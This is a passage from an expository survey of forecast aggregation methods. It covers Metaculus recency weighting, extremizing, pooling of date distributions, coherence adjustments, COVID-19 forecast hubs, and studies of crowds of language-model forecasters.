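Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from 1 (oldest) to N (newest). The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the Community Prediction is the weighted median, the value with half the total weight on each side.

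| Forecasters | Weight of the newest | Newest forecasters who hold about half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.4% | 3 |
| 100 | 5.4% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 42 |

The number of people needed to move the forecast grows roughly with the square root of the crowd's size. In a crowd of 100, the newest 13 can set the Community Prediction by themselves if they agree, while a plain median would take 51. A mean with these weights reduces noise as much as an equal average of about 34 people. Because forecasters' errors are usually correlated, averaging 34 people instead of 100 loses little accuracy.

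### People who update often

This formula gives the most weight to whoever updated last. In a crowd of 100, the person with the 50th most recent forecast has 0.3% of the weight. If she changes her forecast from 30% to 31%, her weight rises to 5.4%, the same as if she had updated on important news. Confirming her forecast without changing it has the same effect.

Recency weighting may work partly because it favors diligent forecasters, even when their track records are unknown. People who return to a question every week and adjust by a point or two are probably following it more closely than people who visited once, and the Good Judgment Project's algorithm also gave extra weight to frequent updaters. The 2021 comparison can't separate this effect from the benefit of fresher information. One risk is that someone who keeps moving toward the Community Prediction gains weight with each update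 without adding any evidence.

### When discounting the past does not help

Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, found much less benefit from simple recency rules. They tested each rule on 650 Metaculus questions, which were open for 145 days and received 893 forecasts on average, and scored it early, midway and late in the time each question was open. The table shows Brier scores.

| Weighting | Median | Mean |
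|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Newest 20% of forecasts only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| Change-point weights | 0.137 | 0.140 |

Keeping only the newest 20% of forecasts did not improve the median, and exponential decay made it worse, probably because of the decay rate. Each forecast got 90% of the weight of the one after it, so the newest seven held about half the weight, however large the crowd. The data also didn't identify individual forecasters, so one person who had updated several times in a day could supply most of those seven. Metaculus's own formula reduces weights more gradually and counts each person once. The earlier comparison also used only each question's final crowd, when more of the forecasts were old.

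The change-point method, called kairosis, estimates when older forecasts stopped being relevant. It sorts forecasts into five equal ranges of probability. For each moment in the question's history, it calculates how likely it is that forecasts before and after that moment come from different distributions. A forecast's weight is the probability that the most recent change came before it. Weights decline smoothly with age when opinion has been steady, but forecasts made before a recent jump in opinion get little weight.

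One example is a question, opened in May 2017, on whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019. Forecasts rose in early August. By October, the method gave weights between 0.8 and 1 to forecasts made after the rise and weights below 0.25 to earlier ones.

This weighting was the only one that beat the plain median on all four of the paper's skill scores. The gain was modest, with a log penalty about 5% lower than the median's on the average question. The method performed about equally well over a wide range of settings, so overfitting is less of a concern. Hassoun and colleagues did not test the geometric mean of odds. They also show cases where the crowd moved the wrong way in response to news and the method moved with it.

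### The dispute over the extremizing factor

The first table's last row shows that extremizing the geometric mean of odds by a factor of 2.5 worsened its log score from 0.370 to 0.386 but slightly improved its Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115. A supporter of extremizing then tried a factor of 1.5 on recent questions, and it beat every other rule in the comparison.

A simple example reproduces this pattern. Suppose a crowd forecasts 80%. The right factor is 1.5 if the crowd is underconfident and such events happen 88.9% of the time, and 1 if the crowd is calibrated.

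| Factor | Forecast | Underconfident crowd: Brier | Underconfident crowd: log | Calibrated crowd: Brier | Calibrated crowd: log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | 88.9% | 0.099 | 0.349 | 0.168 | 0.534 |
| 2.5 | 97.0% | 0.105 | 0.416 | 0.189 | 0.724 |

With the underconfident crowd, a factor of 2.5 is too large. It still slightly improves the Brier score, but it makes the log score worse than no adjustment, because the log score heavily penalizes the occasional confident miss. With the calibrated crowd, every factor above 1 worsens the scores, and a factor of 1.5 worsens them about as much as it improves them for the underconfident crowd.

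The analyst who had run the 847-question comparison argued that Metaculus had moved from the first case toward the second. On the site's calibration measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. He thought that either the forecasters had become more skilled or the crowds had grown. An extremizing factor fitted to the whole history would then correct for underconfidence that had mostly disappeared. He added that some factor will always improve past forecasts unless they were perfectly calibrated, so finding one is no evidence that it will improve future forecasts. Metaculus forecasters can also see the Community Prediction, so they hold less private information for extremizing to recover.

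The supporter replied that a community's confidence should change slowly, so a factor fitted to the latest 100 questions ought to help on the next 100. He gave this about a 70% chance. His opponent tested the idea by refitting the factor on a moving window of 100 questions. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized forecast did slightly better, but the two lines were hard to tell apart on a chart. The opponent offered to bet against the supporter's claim at those odds.

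The sceptic's argument was the stronger one for Metaculus as it was by then. A small extremizing factor, refitted regularly, probably does little harm or good there. The case for extremizing is much stronger for a crowd with a clear recent record of underconfidence. Corrections of this kind are still common for forecasts by AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites work by Phan and colleagues in which Platt scaling improved the Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. Platt scaling fits both an extremizing factor and an upward or downward shift.

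### Extremizing from the base rate

The supporter also looked for a factor that he didn't have to fit. He applied Neyman and Roughgarden's formula, which approaches √3 for large crowds, to the log odds for 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The table shows log scores for the geometric mean of odds and its extremized versions.

| Version | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Not extremized | 0.410 | 0.370 |
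| Extremized from 50%, best factor in hindsight (1.50 and 1.55) | 0.391 | 0.350 |
| Extremized from 50%, factor from the formula | 0.393 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36%, factor from the formula | 0.377 | 0.340 |

The formula's factor, about 1.72 for a crowd of 78, is somewhat larger than the best factor in hindsight but did almost exactly as well. This is encouraging because nobody had tuned the formula to Metaculus. But these 899 questions include the early years, when forecasts were underconfident and almost any moderate factor would have helped.

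The best result came from using 36% as the reference, since 36% of the questions resolved to Yes. Extremizing then raises pooled forecasts between 36% and 50%, whereas a 50% reference would lower them.

Forecasters could not know the 36% figure until the questions had resolved, so they could not have counted on a score as good as 0.340 at the time. The analyst found that the share of Yes answers had been fairly stable over the site's history, though he called this weak evidence. Hundreds of past questions are enough to estimate the share to within a few points. The larger risk is that the kinds of questions on the site will change. The base rate for all of Metaculus may also be a poor reference for a particular question, such as whether a rare disaster will occur.

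Recency weights again improved the score more than extremizing did. The geometric mean of odds scored 0.370 with recency weights and no extremizing, better than the 0.377 it scored with the best extremizing and no recency weights.

### What Metaculus does now

Metaculus used to publish two pooled forecasts, the simpler Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted people by their track records and recalibrated the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a somewhat larger gap, 0.122 against 0.127, when it scored the forecasts over the whole life of each question. Metaculus kept the Community Prediction but deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. The Metaculus Prediction is now available only in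 a tool for exploring past aggregates.

The Community Prediction is still the recency-weighted median. By default, it excludes bot forecasts. When a question opens, the site hides the prediction for a while so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones.

The main change is that forecasts on Metaculus now expire. Forecasters can withdraw a forecast themselves, and unless they choose another setting, the site withdraws it once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update. Forecasters get an email reminder, and their scores stop accumulating until they forecast again, which gives them a reason to return. Metaculus announced revisions to this feature in June 2025.

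Automatic withdrawal handles stale forecasts more bluntly than the weights do. On a question open for two years, a forecast expires after 73 days, whether or not anything relevant has happened. Someone who still holds the same view but misses the email drops out of the pool. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the Community Prediction falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind and there has been no news. This hardly matters in a crowd of hundreds, but many questions have far fewer regular visitors, and their pooled forecasts can move because of who came back.

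## Pooling distributions over dates and quantities, and answers to linked questions

Most of the rules so far pool probabilities for a single yes/no event. Organisers also ask forecasters when something will happen, or how many people will be in hospital next week, and the answer to such a question is a distribution. They also ask linked questions, such as the chance of A and the chance of A and B together. The answers to linked questions must be consistent with each other, and pooling can make consistent answers inconsistent.

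### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Suppose two forecasters estimate when an event will happen. Both give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 4 years, one centred on 2032 and the other on 2052.

The linear pool averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date. The first forecaster gives a 77% chance that the event happens by 2035 and the second gives almost none, so the pool gives 38.7%. Quantile averaging takes the mean of their dates at each percentile. The first forecaster's 10th percentile is about 2027 and the second's is about 2047, so the pooled 10th percentile is 2037.

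| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | two peaks, near 2032 and 2052 | one peak, at 2042 |
| Standard deviation | 10.8 years | 4 years |
| 10th to 90th percentile | 2029 to 2055 | 2037 to 2047 |
| Chance by 2035 | 38.7% | 4.0% |
| Chance between 2037 and 2047 | 10.6% | 78.9% |

The linear pool and quantile averaging both give a mean of 2042. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, here 16 + 100 = 116. Quantile averaging drops the second term. When the forecasts are all normal, quantile averaging gives a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes this as preserving the common shape. The logarithmic pool of these two distributions is also normal, with mean 2042 and standard deviation 4.

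The quantile average puts 79% of its probability on a decade to which each forecaster gives only 10.6%. That is reasonable if the two share a view of the world and one has read too early a date from a noisy chart and the other too late a date, but it looks absurd if they disagree about how the world works, for instance because one thinks existing technology is enough and the other thinks a breakthrough is needed.

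*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) recommends choosing on this basis when there are no outcomes to test against. The researchers simulated an epidemic in a population of 1,000 with four models that assumed different transmission rates. In one version, two of the models also assumed that immunity wanes and two that it lasts. Total cases over the year then fell into separate clusters. The quantile average put a peak between them, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. Waning immunity hardly affects the size of the first peak, so for peak cases the models differed mainly in their transmission rates, and the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes. That rose to 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. In all these runs the truth lay within the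 range of the models' assumptions, and there is no guarantee of that in a real outbreak.

### Why the tests disagree

The best-known comparison, *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013), favours quantiles. It used forecasts of growth and inflation from the U.S. Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average beat the linear pool when the linear pool was too wide. Surprisingly, it also won when the linear pool was too narrow, even though the quantile average is always narrower still. Lichtendahl and his colleagues say the quantile average can win in this case because of its shape. *Forecast combinations* cites later work by Fabio Busetti, who found that quantile averaging also beat the logarithmic pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

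Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, found nearly the opposite for panels of experts. He tested whether the outcomes in 49 studies were consistent with each pooled forecast. At the 5% level, he would reject the quantile average in 28 studies, the equal-weighted linear pool in 2 and the performance-weighted pool in 3.

Overconfidence explains part of the difference. Suppose two forecasters each claim a standard deviation of 4, and their errors are independent. The table compares the actual error of the midpoint of their forecasts with the error each pool implies.

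| Forecasters' actual errors | Actual error of the midpoint | Claimed by quantile average | Typically claimed by linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (calibrated) | 2.8 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 (overconfident) | 5.7 | 4 | 6.9 |

When forecasters are calibrated, the linear pool and the quantile average are both too wide, but the quantile average is closer to the right width. When they are overconfident, the quantile average is overconfident too, while the linear pool widens as they disagree more. Most experts in studies like Cooke's give ranges that are much too narrow, so his result is unsurprising. This doesn't explain why quantile averaging did better for the economists even when the linear pool was too narrow.

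The linear pool averages the forecasts' cumulative curves vertically, and the quantile average averages them horizontally. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes averaging them at an angle in between. The best angle has to be estimated from past data.

Another option is to take the median. Suppose three forecasts are centred on 2032, 2036 and 2052, all with a standard deviation of 4. The forecast centred on 2036 has the middle cumulative probability at every date and the middle date at every percentile, so it is the result whether we take the median of the probabilities or of the dates. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the two medians also agree more generally, under certain conditions. It also finds that the median is better calibrated than the linear pool when the experts are calibrated and independent.

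### Forecast hubs

Epidemiologists have tested these rules on a large scale. From April 2020 the U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each team forecast deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead by giving the values at 23 percentiles. The hub took the mean of the teams' values at each percentile at first, and the median from July 2020.

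The hub scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which averages a penalty over the percentiles. At the 90th percentile, the penalty per death is nine times as large when the outcome is above the stated value as when it is below. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks. The pooled forecast had the best overall score, with 39% less error than a baseline that projected the latest week's deaths forward, compared with 37% less for the best single team. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time. It gave the best forecast less often than any other model, but was in the top half more than 75% of the time. It also tended to forecast too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling.

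Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, explain the change from mean to median. The two scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly, because a single extreme forecast can move a mean of quantiles by any amount. In February 2021, for instance, a backlog of Ohio deaths entered the data as a sudden spike, and the teams' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude.

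They also tested "trained" ensembles, which weight models by recent accuracy. A model's weight is proportional to e^(−θs), where s is its error relative to the baseline over the previous 12 weeks and θ is a number refitted every week. If θ is 2, a model with half the baseline's error gets 2.7 times the weight of one that matches the baseline.

Ray and colleagues fixed their methods in May 2021 and then ran them on new data until March 2022. The trained ensembles were more accurate than the plain median for deaths but less accurate for cases. Good models of deaths stayed good, partly because reported cases give early warning of deaths, but good models of cases did not. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by far. The trained ensemble raised that model's weight just as the wave began to fade, but the model kept predicting growth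 and had the worst score a few weeks later. Limiting any model to 20% or 30% of the weight would have prevented much of the damage, and the hub adopted a 30% limit in January 2022.

In Europe the trained ensembles were worse for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best left some countries with hardly any models. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports that the plain median beat at least three quarters of the individual models in 30 of 32 countries for deaths and 22 for cases, though its case forecasts became overconfident at longer horizons.

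The CDC's influenza forecasts show the same pattern. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three seasons of national hospital admission forecasts with weights based on the previous two, four or six weeks. The table shows the ratio of each version's error to that of the unweighted median, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

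| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one method beat the unweighted median each season, but no single method did so every season. The weighted means performed best in the last season and very badly in the first. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may still be preferable. The results for individual states are more encouraging, with both two-week versions beating the unweighted median in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%.

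The unweighted median also did well against a prediction market. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compares the two on 16 weekly influenza markets from January to May 2026, a small sample from a single season. The hub's median forecast scored better than the market on every measure, and under the Brier and log scores the best mixture of the two gave the market no weight.

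### Dates that may never come

The number of hospital admissions always has a value, but an event may never happen. If a forecaster allows for that, their cumulative probability levels off below 100%, and the remaining percentiles have no date. Quantile averaging fails at those percentiles because a date such as 2040 can't be averaged with "never".

Suppose three forecasters give these chances that an event will have happened.

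| | By 2040 | By 2060 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 85% | 95% |
| Second forecaster | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Third forecaster | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Linear pool | 33% | 55% | 72% |

If we interpolate linearly between 2040 and 2060, the linear pool reaches 50% in about 2055. If the organiser drops the third forecaster, whose own median is "never", the pooled median moves to 2044. If the organiser instead asks everyone to assume that the event will happen at some point, and pools those answers, the median is about 2045. A published median date is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the organiser handled "never" answers.

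AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine-learning researchers about the future of their field, uses a linear pool. Each researcher gives either the years by which the chance of an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, or the chances that it happens within three fixed horizons. The analysts fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers and average the fitted curves at every date. A gamma distribution always approaches 100% eventually, so the method turns any doubt that the event will ever happen into a long delay.

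In the group's 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the way a question is framed can move such dates by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year change between the two surveys.

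The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, reports separately on whether and when artificial general intelligence will arrive. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists was 80%. Assuming that this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition requires the AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

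The 2050 figure excludes the "nevers", so the real gap between it and AI Impacts' 2047 is more than three years. Someone who held both median views would give a 40% chance by 2050, and would reach 50% only at the date that covers 62.5% of her conditional distribution. But the two medians come from separate questions, and anyone on the panel may not hold both views.

### When pooled answers don't add up

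The same problem appears whenever someone takes medians of linked questions separately. Suppose three forecasters give the candidates in a three-way election these chances.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Third forecaster | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |
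| Geometric mean of odds | 29.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 88% |
| Arithmetic mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |

Even if every forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the rules of probability, the panel's medians may not be. The arithmetic mean is always coherent if the forecasters are, because averaging preserves sums. Medians do preserve order, so if every forecaster gives "A and B" a lower chance than "A", the median for "A and B" is also lower.

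Pooling is more error-prone for chains of conditional questions. Suppose three people give event A chances of 90%, 50% and 10%, and give event B chances of 10%, 50% and 90% if A happens. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both events happen. But the three people's own chances of both are 9%, 25% and 9%, which have a median of 9% and a mean of 14.3%. Multiplying the two arithmetic means also gives 25%, so using means instead of medians doesn't fix the problem. The pooler should multiply each person's numbers first, then pool the products.

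Sometimes the answers themselves are inconsistent. AI Impacts also asked when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the pooled chance reached 50% in 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to a requirement for economic deployment. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. AI Impacts pooled both sets of answers the same way, so the gap probably reflects how researchers react to two descriptions of nearly the same thing.

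### Repairing and weighting by coherence

The standard repair replaces incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, measured by the sum of squared changes. Suppose a forecaster gives A 40%, B 50%, and both together 45%. The chance of both can't exceed the chance of A, so the repair moves those two probabilities to their midpoint, 42.5%, and leaves B at 50%.

This repair improves the forecaster's total Brier score whatever happens. The total for the three questions falls by 0.051 if A happens without B, and by 0.00125 otherwise. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that for any incoherent set of forecasts and any continuous strictly proper score, some coherent set scores better in every possible outcome. The guarantee covers only the total. If both events happen, the repaired 42.5% for "A and B" scores worse than the original 45%.

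In 2008, Predd and others had applied the same idea to panels whose members are incoherent or skip questions. They looked for the coherent probabilities closest to all the answers the panel gave. If everyone answers everything coherently, this is the plain average. If one expert gives A 30% and another says only that "not A" has a 50% chance, the closest coherent answer for A is 40%, so both opinions count. The calculation becomes unmanageable with many events, because 20 yes/no events have over a million combinations of outcomes. Predd and colleagues therefore made small groups of related events coherent, one group at a time.

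How much someone's answers must be adjusted to be consistent with each other is also a clue to how carefully they thought. In a 2011 study of nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 U.S. presidential election, Guanchun Wang and colleagues gave less weight to people whose answers needed larger adjustments, and the pooled forecasts improved.

Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked for extra judgments about related statements to measure each person's coherence. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, weighted people by how coherent their original answers had been, and then averaged. In data from two studies, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over an equal-weighted average. The method also helped with people who say 50% when they mean "I don't know". Someone who gives 50% to each of three rival explanations has given 150% in total, so the adjustment reduces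 each to 33.3% and the weighting reduces that person's influence.

Making each person's answers consistent with one another may matter as much as weighting. In a 2018 experiment, David Mandel, Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave intelligence analysts an invented problem whose correct probabilities were known. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the mean absolute error by 61%. That figure includes the benefit of averaging as well as that of the adjustment.

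Unlike accuracy-based weights, coherence weights need no resolved questions, which makes them attractive for events decades away. But coherence is a weak test of knowledge, since someone who gives rain a 1% chance and no rain a 99% chance during a monsoon is perfectly coherent. The weights work when people who are careless about arithmetic are also careless about evidence, which is less likely among experts who have all learned to make their probabilities add up.

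### Checking language models

Language models are easier to test this way than people, because they will answer hundreds of linked questions without fatigue or memory of their earlier answers. Daniel Paleka and colleagues generated such questions automatically in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of the two major parties a 60% chance of winning an election, the trader sells it a one-dollar bet on each party for 60 cents. She collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so she profits whoever wins.

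The models with fewer inconsistencies tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. This makes the checks useful for long-range questions, and Paleka and colleagues released a set of questions that resolves in 2028. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that when a model is tested on past events, its training data may already include the outcomes. Consistency checks avoid this problem because they don't use outcomes.

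However, a model can pass these checks without forecasting well. A model that gives 50% to both a question and its opposite is consistent but useless. Training a model to pass the checks could also weaken the link between passing and accuracy. The checks are therefore better at identifying bad forecasters than good ones.

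## Tests of crowds that include language models

A language model can answer a large number of forecasting questions, so almost any panel can include one. Whether it improves the pooled forecast depends on both its accuracy and whether its forecasts add information that the rest of the panel lacks.

The idea of combining human and machine forecasts is older than these models. IARPA, the U.S. intelligence agency that ran the geopolitical tournaments of 2011 to 2015, later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where research teams built systems to do this. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes/no questions from a live tournament. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this median and the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, points out that Schoenegger's team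 tried no rule except the median and did not explain why the models' errors should cancel.

A test on 31 questions can also miss large differences. If the difference between two crowds' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the average difference over 31 questions has a standard error of 0.027. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters by only 0.031 on the same scale.

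### When a weaker forecaster helps

The decomposition of the crowd's error shows exactly when a weaker forecaster improves on a stronger one. Let B₁ be the stronger forecaster's average Brier score, B₂ the weaker one's, and D the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the weaker forecaster has weight w, the blend scores

(1 − w)B₁ + wB₂ − w(1 − w)D

Giving the weaker forecaster some weight beats using the stronger one alone only if the gap in skill, B₂ − B₁, is smaller than D. The best weight for the weaker forecaster is then 1/2 − (B₂ − B₁)/(2D).

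Suppose two forecasters typically differ by 20 points, so D, the mean squared difference between their forecasts, is 0.04. If the weaker one's score is 0.02 worse, the best weight on it is 25%, and the blend beats the stronger forecaster by 0.0025. If they typically differ by only 10 points, D is 0.01, and the same weaker forecaster should get no weight. Forecasters who make the same errors have a small D, so the formula measures relative skill and correlated errors in the same units.

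### Pairs of weaker models

Peng and colleagues asked whether two weaker models can match a stronger one without using its forecasts. They used ForecastBench, which collects models' forecasts on open questions and scores them once the questions resolve. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. In each group, they found the model with the best Brier score and tested every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. For the learned rules, they fitted a separate weight for each model on half the questions and scored the result on the other half.

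| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Pairs that did so | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

The first column of results is too favorable because Peng and colleagues picked the winning pair in each group after seeing the test scores, and each group contains about 70 pairs on average. The second column is closer to what a pooler could expect from a pair chosen without seeing those scores. But they also used the test questions to pick the strongest model, which makes that model harder to beat.

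Learned weights did much better than equal ones here, unlike in most of the economic studies behind the forecast combination puzzle. One reason is that Peng and colleagues estimated only two weights from at least 500 questions. Another is that the weights on probabilities did not have to add up to 1. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4 turn forecasts of 40% and 60% into 44%, so the rule can correct models whose probabilities for Yes are too high. But Peng and colleagues concluded from a control that recalibrating single models could not generally explain the gains.

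They also split the questions at random, so the weights came from the same period as the test questions and were not checked against a change in the models' relative skill.

Adding models barely helped. With learned weights on probabilities, the number of successful groups rose from 11 to 12 with three models and returned to 11 with four or five. The weaker models did especially well on finance questions, where the strongest models scored between 0.210 and 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. There was less room for improvement in politics, where the strongest models scored between 0.075 and 0.111.

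### Accurate models that agree with one another

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone limited to five forecasts per question should take them all from the best model. They used 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, four general-purpose models, and a version of GPT-OSS-120B with extra training in forecasting. They scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

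The best team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Its score is on a scale where answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The table shows how much the score falls when the pooler can't use one of the models and picks the best team from the rest.

| Model left out | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6 |
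| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other. Combining only these two improved on the better one by at most 0.6 points, while adding the specially trained model improved the score by about 2.7 points.

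These differences are small. A loss of 1.7 points is about 0.012 on the log score, and 113 questions are too few to measure that reliably. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team and scored it on the same questions. They gave no confidence intervals and treat only the ranking of contributions as robust. They work at Mantic, a London company that builds forecasting systems, so an independent test on new questions would be useful. Their conclusion that a second forecast from the same model helps less than one from a different model of similar skill agrees with the evidence on people who guess twice.

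### Remembered answers and learned weights

A pooler who weights models by their performance on past questions may be rewarding them for remembering outcomes from before their training cutoffs. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage. Feature leakage is their term for later information that gets into the evidence a model is given.

Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without letting them search the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that had resolved before its training cutoff and for 44% of the later ones. In the original set of 208 questions, five small models run on a personal machine had a pooled Brier score 36% worse than that of ten large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, the difference was 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second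 place to ninth, and the small LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth.

Letting models search can make the problem of leaked outcomes worse. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) reran searches for 60 questions after they had settled, using the search services' own filters to exclude later pages. With one service, the filtered results practically stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. A model had a Brier score of 0.080 when it forecast from those results, and 0.224 when it used results recorded while the questions were open.

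Douven then used the 94 clean questions to compare ways of pooling the forecasts of all 15 models. Two of the rules, a logistic regression and a small neural network, were learned from 160 earlier questions. The logistic regression gives each model a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| 50% every time | 0.250 |
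| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Both learned rules beat every individual model and every simple average. But only the logistic regression did better than answering 50% to every question, and only slightly, so much of the gain probably came from removing the models' overconfidence.

Douven argues that the learned rules exploit differences in the models' errors. The logistic regression tended to give larger weights to models whose errors had less in common with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the size of a model's weight had almost no relation to its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models got negative weights. Bates and Granger's formula can also give negative weights when errors are highly correlated. With 15 weights and 160 questions, some of the negative signs may be due to chance.

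His other evidence is a formula that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku 4.5's probability from Gemini Pro's, treats the difference as log odds, and converts it into a probability. This scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as good as the logistic regression. The difference always lies between −1 and 1, so the forecasts always lie between 27% and 73%. These limits help when every model is overconfident, whether or not the two models' errors are complementary.

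### Repeated runs of one model

The same model gives different answers when asked twice, especially if it searches the web and finds different pages. Averaging K independent runs lowers the expected Brier score by σ²(1 − 1/K), where σ is the standard deviation of the runs. Five runs therefore give 80% of the possible gain.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested an agent on 400 ForecastBench questions. The agent is a language model that searches in several steps before it answers, and it keeps structured notes with a running probability and the evidence for and against. Accuracy improved as he averaged more runs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, the notes reduced the typical spread between runs from 9.4 points to 3.0. By the formula, averaging five runs then improves the Brier score by less than 0.001,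 compared with about 0.007 without the notes. The notes themselves helped more than averaging did, improving the score of the five-run average from about 0.045 to 0.025. The notes did not help GPT-5.4.

Averaging can lose an insight that only one run finds. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, which it did not. Their average was 57%. One run gave 28% based on the fact that the site uses fixed map images, which take a long time to update, and the other four missed this. In Murphy's preliminary tests, having another model read all five lines of reasoning and pick out the best argument did worse than a plain average.

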